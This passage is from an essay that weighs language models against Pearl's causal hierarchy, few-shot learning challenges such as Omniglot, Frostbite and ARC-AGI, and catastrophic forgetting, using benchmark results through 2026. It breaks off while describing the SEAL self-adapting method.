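Text also describes causes and effects, so a language model might learn about them the way it learns other facts. Pearl gave a reason to doubt this when he divided questions into three levels and placed deep learning at the lowest. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he wrote that no learning machine of the day could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered, such as what would happen if a government banned cigarettes.

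### Three levels and a table of kidney stones

Pearl gives each level its own notation:

- Association, P(y | x), is the probability of y among cases in which somebody observes x.
- Intervention, P(y | do(x)), is the probability of y if somebody makes x happen.
- Counterfactual, P(y_x | x′, y′), is the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ happened instead.

He argued that no amount of information from one level is generally enough to answer questions at a higher one. The standard example is a set of results for two kidney-stone treatments.

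| Cured | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better on small stones and on large ones but worse overall. This is because most of A's patients had large stones, which are harder to cure, while most of B's had small ones. To estimate what would happen if everybody got the same treatment, one has to weight the cure rates by how common each size is among all 700 patients:

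P(cured | do(treatment)) = Σ_z P(cured | treatment, z) × P(z)

Here z is the stone size. Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones (51%) and 343 had large ones (49%), so:

- A: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 ≈ 0.83
- B: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 ≈ 0.78

After this adjustment, A is better by about five percentage points.

Adjusting for stone size is right only if it influenced both the choice of treatment and the chance of a cure, and nothing else influenced both. The table doesn't show whether this was so. Suppose the same numbers came from a trial that assigned two drugs at random, and the first two rows were for patients whose blood pressure was low or high a week later. Drug B would then be better, partly because it lowers blood pressure, and adjusting for blood pressure would wrongly remove that benefit. The right choice would therefore change even though the numbers stayed the same. Pearl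 pointed out that the data can't test a graph like the one for the kidney stones, in which arrows connect every pair of variables.

Experiments have a similar limit at the third level. If each of two treatments cures half of its patients in a large trial, the same people might recover under either treatment, or each treatment might cure exactly the people the other doesn't. The trial would produce the same results in both cases, so it can't establish whether a patient who died under one treatment would have lived under the other.

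### Is text observational data?

Some writers apply this result to language models. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) claims that any system that learns only from observational data, including nearly all current language models, is "provably restricted to Level 1 inference".

However, the theorem applies to observations with no causal assumptions added, and text contains many such assumptions. A medical article might report a randomised trial, or mention that doctors gave treatment A to the harder cases. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) called this a loophole in *Causal Parrots*. They noted that one can infer that altitude affects temperature from measurements, or read it on Wikipedia. A model that predicts encyclopedia text well will therefore get some causal questions right.

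They didn't think this amounted to causal ability. They conjectured that a model answers a causal question correctly only when its training data contained the fact and repeating it was the best way to reduce the training error. They admitted that proving this would require identifying where the facts in the training data came from, which they considered arguably infeasible.

One of their own experiments counts against the strictest version of the conjecture. They asked about chains of causes among invented things named Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, which no model can have read about. GPT-3 got none of the six questions right, and GPT-4 got all six. But these questions are far easier than the kidney-stone problem, because they require only the rule that a cause of a cause is also a cause.

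Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether a system can learn a method for finding causes merely by watching someone else use it:

1. They created small worlds of five variables, A to E, with different causal links each time.
2. An expert program changed each variable in turn to see what happened, then used what it had found to make a chosen variable as large as possible.
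3. A neural network learned to imitate recordings of the expert. In none of them did D affect E, even indirectly.
4. The network then had to act for itself in new worlds in which D strongly affected E.

The agent earned close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched simple rules based on correlation. In another experiment, it learned to test only the relevant variables, in combinations it had never seen.

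The team then tried Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, on a game in which the player has to discover whether colour, shape or texture earns the reward. The four worked examples in the prompt covered only two of these features. Chinchilla could still identify the third when it earned the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

These results don't contradict Pearl's theorem, because the systems collected new experimental data during the test. They do show that learning passively is not the same as learning from observations alone. Lampinen and colleagues point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads the paper. Their worlds were small, though, and the recordings showed an expert who experimented well, so the results show that such learning is possible but not how much today's models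 have learned from the internet.

The objection is also less relevant to current models, many of which have had reinforcement learning after pretraining. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places bandit algorithms, a simple kind of learning by trial and error, at Pearl's second level.

### Recalling known causes

In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on existing causal benchmarks. According to a later update of the survey *Deep Causal Learning* (2022), the models got 92% on counterfactual questions, 20 points above the previous best, and 86% on identifying necessary and sufficient causes in short cases. They also beat specialised algorithms at deciding which of two variables causes the other.

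That last comparison was between two different tasks. The algorithms had columns of numbers, while the language models had the names and descriptions of the variables. A model that reads "altitude" and "temperature" can answer from memory without analysing anything. Since the test measures recall, having read the answer in training isn't cheating.

Recalling well-documented causes earns a grade of "met". Chatbots routinely explain why bread rises or what causes scurvy, and they learned most of this in pretraining. The grade doesn't cover whole networks of causes, because Zečević and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 did as badly as earlier models at reproducing causal graphs that researchers already knew, though that result may be out of date.

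### Calculating from a given graph

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, tests models on calculations like the kidney stone one. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a program starts with a causal graph and a question from one of Pearl's three levels, computes the yes-or-no answer, and uses templates to turn the problem into English. Early models did slightly better than guessing. Recent reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer, regularly score over 90%.

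*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) identifies easier ways to get such a score. Many CLadder questions give the probability of an outcome with and without a treatment, and ask whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. Comparing the two probabilities nearly always gives the right answer. The same comparison picks the wrong treatment in the kidney-stone table, so such reversals must be rare among these questions.

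The team also trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features of the questions, and it scored 87%. They then removed information from the questions:

- Without the causal graph and background conditions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.
- Without some or all of the probabilities, which makes the answer impossible to calculate, models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.
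- In one question that GPT-5.2 always got right, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" made it wrong nearly every time.

Clarke and colleagues think the models have probably seen CLadder questions in training and learned their patterns. This is plausible, but the first two results are stronger evidence that the test is flawed than that the models reason poorly. When part of a question is missing, a good reasoner may guess what it was, and will often be right if the questions are predictable.

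Their last piece of evidence is also hard to interpret. On CounterBench, a similar set of yes-or-no counterfactual questions, leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is no better than guessing. But the random forest, which does no causal reasoning, scored 79.1%. This means CounterBench also contains clues that give away answers, so it isn't a clean test of whether the models can reason.

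Models have met the requirement to calculate from a given causal graph only on proxy tests, so how they met it is also uncertain. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on causal problems also helped a model on other causal benchmarks, but those benchmarks include CLadder.

A better test would present the kidney-stone numbers under invented names, with two different stories. In one, the third variable influences the choice of treatment, and in the other it is a result of the treatment. A system that understands the causal graph should adjust for that variable only in the first story, and so recommend a different treatment in each. A system that relies on the numbers alone, or on having read that one should always adjust, would recommend the same treatment in both and get one wrong.

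### Inferring causes from correlations

Causal discovery is the task of finding the causal graph from data. Sometimes correlations alone are enough. Suppose that A and B both correlate with C but not with each other, and that no other variables are involved. Then A and B must both be causes of C, since any other arrangement of arrows would make A and B correlate. But if A and C correlate only until B is held fixed, the graph could be A → B → C, A ← B ← C, or A ← B → C, and there is no way to tell which from the correlations.

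In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) built the Corr2Cause test from such problems, with two to six variables. Each question lists all the correlations and proposes a causal claim, and the model must decide whether the claim is true in every causal graph that fits the correlations. Only about 15% of the claims are valid, so a model could get 85% accuracy by rejecting everything. They therefore used F1, which here combines the share of valid claims that the model accepts with the share of accepted claims that are valid. Random guessing scored 20.4, GPT-4 scored 29.1, and the best of the 17 models scored 33.4.

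Further training on the task raised the best score to 94.7, but the model had mostly learned the questions' wording and variable names. Rewording the claims lowered its score to 55.5. Keeping the wording but renaming the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X lowered it to 67.9.

The PC algorithm, a standard method, can solve these problems. It removes links between independent variables, then works out the direction of the remaining links. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) had five models follow these steps one question at a time. All five improved, and the results held up when the researchers changed the names and wording. As with composition, supplying a strategy in the prompt worked where training on thousands of examples had not. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025), which tested DeepSeek-R1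 and OpenAI's o3-mini on Corr2Cause, found that reasoning models also do better than conventional ones.

### Choosing the experiments

A scientist usually has to decide what to measure. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) left that decision to models, which had to find the direct causes of an outcome in a simulated population. They could spend a limited budget on observing the population or experimenting on it. The variables had meaningless names, so the models could not answer from memory.

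Direct causes are difficult to identify because a change in one variable can affect the outcome through another. If X₁ changes X₂ and X₂ changes the outcome, an experiment on X₁ alone makes X₁ look like a direct cause. To test whether it is one, one has to change X₁ while holding X₂ fixed.

When Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 results from controlled experiments of this kind, it identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases. With results from experiments that left the other variables free, it did so in 9 of 15. When it designed its own experiments, it rarely held any variables fixed. Multiplying its budget by 125 raised its success rate from 17% to 78%, mostly because it tested more variables. Even then, only 15% of its attempts included a controlled experiment. Across all the models, the researchers attributed 94.5% of errors to poor evidence-gathering rather than misreading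 good evidence.

GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and got every case right. The other two models that ran such experiments unprompted scored 60% and 53%. These scores are consistent with a set of only 15 problems, in which case Astra's true success rate could be as low as about 80%. Textbook statistics are also enough to solve the task, since a short scripted procedure succeeded in 299 of 300 trials.

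*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) uses problems that are closer to real work. The output of a greenhouse, a data centre or some other system has dropped, and the model gets 15 experiments to work out why and recommend a repair. The system has about 25 controls, some of which only relieve the symptoms. Chen and colleagues assigned the controls' causal roles at random so that models couldn't rely on what they knew about greenhouses. A repair counts only if it achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and the model's account of the causes is mostly right.

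GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every open-weight model stayed below 4%. When two independent causes each explained part of the loss, even Astra found a working repair only 6% of the time. Most models did better when the question specified which effect to measure, and two Claude models answered all 50 such questions correctly.

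Astra got only 62% of those questions right, despite being the best at repairs. This may be partly because of how the researchers set up the task. On a harder set of questions about the same kind of simulated world, Astra scored 77% when it could write code within a single prompt and 41% when the work was divided into fixed stages. Scores like these depend on both the model and the setup. The 90% threshold for repairs comes from a search of the hidden model, so it doesn't indicate how well a human engineer would do.

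Models partly meet the requirement for causal discovery. The best model can find direct causes in small, tidy worlds, and several can interpret a well-designed experiment, but all of them fail most repairs. Causal reasoning as a whole should get the same grade, because Pearl's complaint was about interventions that are new to the machine.

### Pearl's remedy

Pearl wanted to equip learning machines with the tools of causal analysis. Liu and colleagues tried something similar by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 tools for working out causal structure. These made no difference at the smallest or the largest budget, apparently because they check conclusions and the model had not gathered enough evidence to reach any. But with four basic statistical tools, the model did better on the smallest budget than it did without them on the largest.

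A written five-step procedure also led three models that had never run a controlled experiment to run several per problem, and they then scored 87%, 73% and 40%. So the models could run the right kind of experiment once it was described to them, but the description alone did not make them as accurate as Astra. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why Astra did better, so Pearl's claim that machines need new causal machinery remains unsettled.

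## Judging learning from few examples

A model that looks for causes has to learn as much as it can from a limited number of experiments. Several lists name learning from few examples as a separate gap. Marcus's example was the invented word "schmister", which people can use as soon as somebody defines it. In *Deep learning*, he also cited his own experiment, in which seven-month-old babies picked up an abstract rule from two minutes of examples. The networks he was criticising worked best with thousands or millions of examples.

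### One letter and two hours of Frostbite

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, put numbers on the gap with two challenges.

The first challenge uses handwritten characters. Networks of the time learned to recognise digits from about 6,000 examples of each, but a person can recognise an unfamiliar letter after seeing it once. Lake and two co-authors had tested this ability in 2015 with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. The task was to match one drawing of a character to the same character among 20 drawn by somebody else. People had an error rate of 4.5%, compared with 13.5% for a standard deep network and 3.3% for a program Lake's group had built to treat characters as sequences of pen strokes. But people can also split a new letter into strokes, draw new versions of it and invent other letters that would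 suit the same alphabet. The challenge was to build a machine that could do all of this.

The second challenge is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), published in 2015, learned 49 Atari games from the pixels and the score. It trained on 924 hours of play per game, while the professional gamer it was compared with practised each game for about two hours. On Frostbite, DQN reached less than 10% of the professional's score. A later version reached 83%, but its score was only 46% of the professional's after 231 hours and below 3.5% after two hours. Two of the authors roughly matched the professional after watching two minutes of expert play and practising for at most 20 minutes.

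One reviewer objected that DQN started with nothing, whereas people come to a new game after years of solving similar problems. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, since people never start from scratch and machines would have to learn to use earlier knowledge in the same way.

The objection still matters for grading, because the lists combine three quantities:

- the data a system needs to train from scratch;
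- the data it needs to learn a new task once it has been trained;
- how much better it gets at learning as it gains experience.

The Frostbite comparison counts all of the machine's training data but only the person's two hours of practice at the game. A machine could learn the game in two hours as well and still have needed far more data beforehand.

### Training from scratch

New training methods have greatly reduced the first quantity on Atari games. EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues published in 2021, learns to predict how a game will respond to each move and then plans by searching through imagined moves, so it learns more from each real one. It started learning each game with random weights. After two hours of play on each of 26 games, its mean score was 194% of the human score and its median 109%. Its results varied widely between games, however, and on Frostbite itself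 it scored roughly 300 points, against 4,335 for the professional.

For language, the most direct test is the BabyLM challenge, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues first ran in 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters by age 13. On the challenge's tests, which cover grammar and the GLUE tasks, the best entries beat some models trained on trillions of words. However, these entries made many passes over the same text, and the tests require much less than a 13-year-old can do. Putting simpler texts first, to imitate childhood, mostly didn't help.

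The companies behind the leading models rarely publish how much text they train on, but Meta said it used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 in 2024. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about three-quarters of a word in English, so the comparison with a child is:

15 trillion × 0.75 ≈ 11 trillion words

11 trillion ÷ 100 million ≈ 110,000

Llama 3.1 was therefore trained on about 110,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has encountered. The comparison is uneven, because the model also learned programming, law and several languages, and because the word count leaves out everything a child sees and touches. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much raw data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. But children born blind also learn to speak fluently, so vision is unlikely to explain most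 of the difference.

### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning reduced the second quantity by moving the work of learning into pretraining. Ordinary text often introduces something and then uses it. A textbook defines a term and applies it a paragraph later, and a phrase book lists one translation after another in the same format. A model predicts the later lines better if it uses the earlier ones, so pretraining rewards picking up a pattern partway through a document. The model can then do the same with a definition or a few examples in a user's prompt.

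In 2020 Brown and colleagues tried something close to the schmister example. They showed GPT-3 an invented word with its definition and a sentence that used it, then defined another word and asked for a sentence. For "Gigamuru", defined as a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote about a speaker who had received one as a gift from an uncle and loved to play it at home. The researchers gave only a handful of these demonstrations and did not score them. Using a word in a sentence is also easier than working out whether your best friend has a schmister, but current chatbots can do both, even with a different word and different ages.

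A harder test uses Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues assembled a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. Google reported the next year that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with all of this in its prompt, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues then found that nearly all of the benefit came from the translated sentences rather than the explanations of grammar, even though models could learn a simple concept from a definition.

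GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few lines only because it had already processed a vast amount of text. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) calculated that its training text, over 400 billion tokens, would take more than 5,000 years to speak aloud without a pause, counting each token as a word.

### Chollet's definition and the first ARC puzzles

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that a machine's skill at a task is weak evidence of its intelligence, because developers can produce skill by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it already knows, how much experience it gets, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that learns more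 is more intelligent by this definition.

Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has a few pairs of before-and-after grids. The solver has to infer the rule, such as filling every enclosed area with yellow, and apply it to a new grid. As *PotARCin* (2026) explains, the example pairs are the experience in Chollet's sense, and the inferred rule is the skill. The puzzles require no language and only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

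Making language models bigger barely improved their scores. A program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations won a 2020 competition by solving about 20% of the puzzles, while GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), even the latest models did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026 if they had to answer without reasoning first. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests and awards prizes for progress on them.

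Two other methods worked. Test-time training, which briefly trains a network on the examples in each puzzle before it answers, reached 53.5% in 2024. The other method is to train models to reason at length before they answer. A preview of OpenAI's o3, trained this way, reached 87.5% that December, at great expense. Scores are now close to the maximum.

CompressARC, a small system, also reduced the first quantity. It has no pretraining and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. ARC Prize reports that it scored 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

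That version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules or require the solver to work out what a symbol stands for, and they take people about five minutes on average instead of 30 seconds. Progress was very fast:

- o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025.
- Claude Opus 4.5 was at 37.6% by late 2025, according to ARC Prize, and a system built on Gemini 3 Pro that repeatedly revised its answers reached 54%.
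- By September 2026 the score was 95.0%, in the company's own table for the launch of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

It is hard to tell how much of this rise comes from better learning. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, with a prompt that gives neither the test's name nor the colour each number stands for. Yet the foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in its written reasoning, called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the official code. Gemini had therefore probably seen a lot of ARC data in training. A developer can also have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train on the correct solutions. A model with that much practice has less to learn from the examples in each new puzzle. Chollet thought practice of this kind could raise a model's skill without making it better at learning. Gemini's use of the colour code doesn't show how much such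 practice raised the scores.

A high score can also come from the wrong rule. In 2025 Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues gave o3 a simpler set of ARC-style puzzles and asked it to state the rule it had used. o3 matched people's accuracy, but its rules relied on surface features more often than people's did.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Each game has several levels, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

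The score depends on how many actions the player needs, including those spent exploring. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats this as a measure of learning efficiency. For each level, the calculation is:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The human figure is the median among people who completed the level, and the credit for beating it is capped. If people need 10 actions, a machine that needs 20 gets 25% on that level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total, so a machine that completes it as efficiently as people do and then gets stuck scores 6.7%.

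The scoring is therefore harsh, but the first AI results were poor even allowing for that. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that in a 2025 preview, over 1,200 people played more than 3,900 games, mostly with success, while the best AI entry scored 12.58%. When the full test came out, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AI score, at 0.50%.

Six months later GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, which is the software that passes information between the model and the game. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each setting of how much the model reasons:

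| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning outside it. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the Standard harness. On that same harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

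Losing its reasoning between moves had also hurt Sol's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was kept and its record was condensed.

The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model runs under the same conditions. The adapter seems fairer for comparing machines with people, since human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. That criticism doesn't fit the two features ARC Prize describes, which are general tools for long conversations and contain no hints about the games. Earlier harnesses did contain such hints. One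 raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep using more actions than humans even after they could finish the games, and acknowledged that this was wrong. It still doesn't call Astra AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, which real work often lacks.

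ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. People cost less than Astra, whose best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. The human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Although ARC Prize kept the scored games private and made them different from the public ones, a company could still train on thousands of generated games of the same general kind.

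### Getting better at learning

The psychologist Harry Harlow demonstrated the third quantity with monkeys in 1949. A monkey chose between two objects, one of which hid food. The food stayed with the same object for several tries, then Harlow introduced a new pair. At first the monkeys learned each pair slowly. After about 300 pairs they needed only one try, and over 95% of their second choices were correct. Knowledge of earlier objects couldn't help with new ones, so the monkeys must have learned how to solve this kind of problem.

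Neural networks can do the same. In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on a long series of problems like Harlow's. They then fixed its weights, and it still learned each new pair from a single try. Similar training taught Lake and Baroni's 2023 network to combine invented words. Pretraining seems to have a comparable effect on a much larger scale, since larger models benefit more from examples in their prompts.

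In all of these cases, the system improves while developers are training it, whereas the monkeys improved simply by meeting more problems. A chatbot that has helped a user with fifty unfamiliar tasks usually starts the next one with the same weights and whatever notes it has kept. Whether it can build on that experience is a question about learning that accumulates.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure whether experience with earlier games improves learning on later ones, because its scores don't depend on the order of the games. A suitable test would give people and models 20 new games in a row, with the order shuffled for each player. If experience improves learning, players who get a game last should need fewer actions on it than players who get it first.

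### What people inherit

Evolution complicates any comparison with people. Griffiths suggests thinking of it as the human equivalent of pretraining. Machines would then do in one step what evolution and childhood do in two. On this view, a baby that expects objects to persist already has a head start, and the ratio of 110,000 exaggerates how much better people are at learning than machines.

However, the genome is too small to pass on much knowledge directly. It has about three billion letters with four possible values each, which is at most 750 megabytes. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, or about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times as much. Evolution could have supplied a good way of learning and some useful expectations, but not a large store of facts. It also can't have prepared anyone for reading or for the video game Frostbite.

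Griffiths also gives a reason to think that the first quantity matters less than the lists assumed. People have to learn quickly because they live for less than a million hours and can't copy what they know into another brain. Machines face neither limit, so a company can pay for the training once and copy the result. Machines still need to learn from little data where little exists, as in cosmology, or when they have to adapt to one user.

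### Three grades

Learning from few examples is still an open problem for systems trained from scratch. EfficientZero and CompressARC show that new methods can make a narrow system learn from little data, but nobody has trained a generally capable system on a dataset nearly as small as the 100 million words a child hears.

Trained models can learn a new task when a user explains it in a prompt with a definition or a few examples. Chatbots do this every day, so the grade for such tasks is "met". This ability came mainly from scaling up pretraining. Marcus was right that deep learning lacked a mechanism for learning from verbal definitions in 2018, but adding one didn't require a new kind of system. For working out an unfamiliar environment, the grade is "met on proxy tests only", and it rests largely on one model's results in one set of closed games. Training models to reason and software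 that preserves their reasoning both contributed to those results.

Models partly meet the requirement of getting better at learning. Training on many tasks improves their ability to learn, as Lake and colleagues hoped, but there is little evidence that this ability keeps improving through the models' own experience once they are in use.

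## Judging learning that accumulates

Harlow's monkeys got better at learning as they worked on more problems. Russell wanted machines to improve in a similar way, but on the scale of science. In his getAbstract interview, he asked for systems that build up concepts and theories and use them to learn from new information, instead of starting from scratch each time.

### Black holes and backgammon

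Russell illustrated this in his book with the detection of gravitational waves in 2015. Two black holes had merged 1.4 billion years earlier, and the waves stretched space on Earth by about one part in 2.5 sextillion. Researchers recognised the signal because they had already calculated its shape from general relativity, which relies on older concepts such as mass and acceleration. Russell argued that no learner could infer merging black holes from raw measurements in one step, however much data it had.

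He thought machines lacked two abilities that this kind of progress requires. The first is working out which facts are relevant to a new problem. Anyone who wants to predict traffic on San Francisco's Bay Bridge knows to consider the day of the week and baseball games, and to ignore black holes. In 2019, engineers usually had to make these choices for the machine.

The second is inventing concepts. A backgammon player who rolls the same number on both dice gets extra moves. A program that learns the rules by watching can describe them much more concisely once it has defined "doubles". Programs could already invent definitions like this in simple cases, but a complex theory allows far too many possible definitions for a program to try them all.

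Accumulating knowledge is different from not forgetting. A company could train a separate network for each of a thousand tasks and forget nothing, but the last task would be as hard to learn as the first. Physicists, by contrast, can use relativity without remembering the observations that led to it.

### How new training destroys old knowledge

Neural networks have trouble even retaining what they have learned. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an experiment that Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, until it got them all right. They then trained it only on the 17 sums that include a two. Within five rounds, its score on the first set had fallen to 20%. After five more it was 1%, and by round 15 it was zero.

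This happens because the network stores both sets of sums in the same weights. Training on the second set changes the weights to reduce errors on that set, even if this increases errors on the first. If the two sets are mixed, training has to find weights that suit both. People also forget old material when they learn something similar, but gradually.

Two later findings make the problem look less severe. Networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could sometimes relearn it very quickly, so some of the knowledge must have survived. When researchers first trained a network on random examples from a subject with regular patterns, later training in that subject no longer caused catastrophic forgetting. Pretraining gives language models an enormous amount of such preparation, so the 1989 result may overstate how easily they forget.

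### Three remedies

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed protecting the weights that matter most to earlier tasks. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, trains the network on task B by minimising

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

L_B is the error on task B, θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_A,i is its value after training on task A. F_i estimates how sharply the error on A rises when that weight moves, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights.

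Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1 after training on A. The error on A is 5(w₁ − 1)² + 0.05(w₂ − 1)², so F is 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. The error on B is (w₁ + w₂ − 4)². With λ = 1, the results are:

| Training on B | w₁ | w₂ | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| No protection | 2.00 | 2.00 | 5.05 | 0.00 |
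| Equal springs (F = 5.05 for both) | 1.44 | 1.44 | 0.99 | 1.25 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 1.02 | 2.89 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The method makes nearly all of its changes to the weight that task A hardly uses. Springs of equal stiffness prevent the network from learning task B properly, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained networks on a series of digit-recognition tasks.

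They also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn, counting human-level play as one point per game. Without protection, the total stayed below one point. With it, the agents learned several games, though not as well as ten separate networks would have. The agents also had help from a component that recognised which game they were playing, a few weights reserved for each game, and a store of recent experience. When Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments, the method greatly reduced forgetting but made new tasks slightly harder to learn.

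A second remedy is replay, which mixes examples from earlier tasks into the new training. It works well, but the amount of old data to store and repeat grows with the number of tasks. A third is to add new weights for each task and freeze the old ones. This protects earlier skills completely, but the network grows with every task, and old skills help with new tasks only if the designers connect the old weights to the new ones.

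### Frozen weights and written notes

Companies that run chatbots mostly avoid the problem by leaving the weights alone after release. A user who tells a chatbot that it did well doesn't change them. Instead, developers rely on four substitutes:

- Long context: the prompt includes the whole conversation, or a large set of documents.
- Retrieval: a search program finds relevant passages in a store and adds them to the prompt.
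- Written notes: the model records what seems useful and reads it in later sessions.
- Periodic retraining: the developer trains a new version on newer data, usually mixed with old data.

Retraining counts as learning, but the developer decides when it happens and what goes into it. What a model learns from a long prompt lasts only until the session ends. Retrieval preserves text, but the model has to work out what the text implies each time it retrieves it.

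Notes are harder to classify. Russell himself pointed out that later scientists had only the books and papers of earlier ones, not their experiences. Science accumulates outside people's heads, so it would be inconsistent to reject a machine's notes as accumulated learning just because its weights stay the same. But a physicist who reads about electric fields also practises until they can recall the concept without looking it up, which a model with frozen weights can't do between sessions.

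A test could distinguish accumulated understanding from stored answers. One copy of a model would work in a company for six months and keep its notes, while a new copy would get only the company's documents. Both would then do tasks whose answers are in neither the notes nor the documents. If the first copy has learned anything general from experience, it should do better, and its advantage should grow over another six months of work.

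Existing memory benchmarks mostly test recall. LongMemEval, which Di Wu and colleagues released in 2024, has 500 questions about facts scattered through long chat histories, including facts that later changed. Commercial assistants and long-context models lost about 30% of their accuracy compared with easier conditions. In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 near zero on storing new long-term memories. They treated long context as a workaround for this missing ability, so the score depends on their definition of memory as well as on what the model could do. Software for keeping notes has also improved since GPT-5's release in August 2025.

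### Changing the weights after release

Other researchers are trying to let models update themselves. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL around the idea that students learn better from their own notes than from rereading a textbook. It works as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and writes down statements that follow from it.
2. The system trains the model on those statements.
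3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the kinds of statements that led to better answers.

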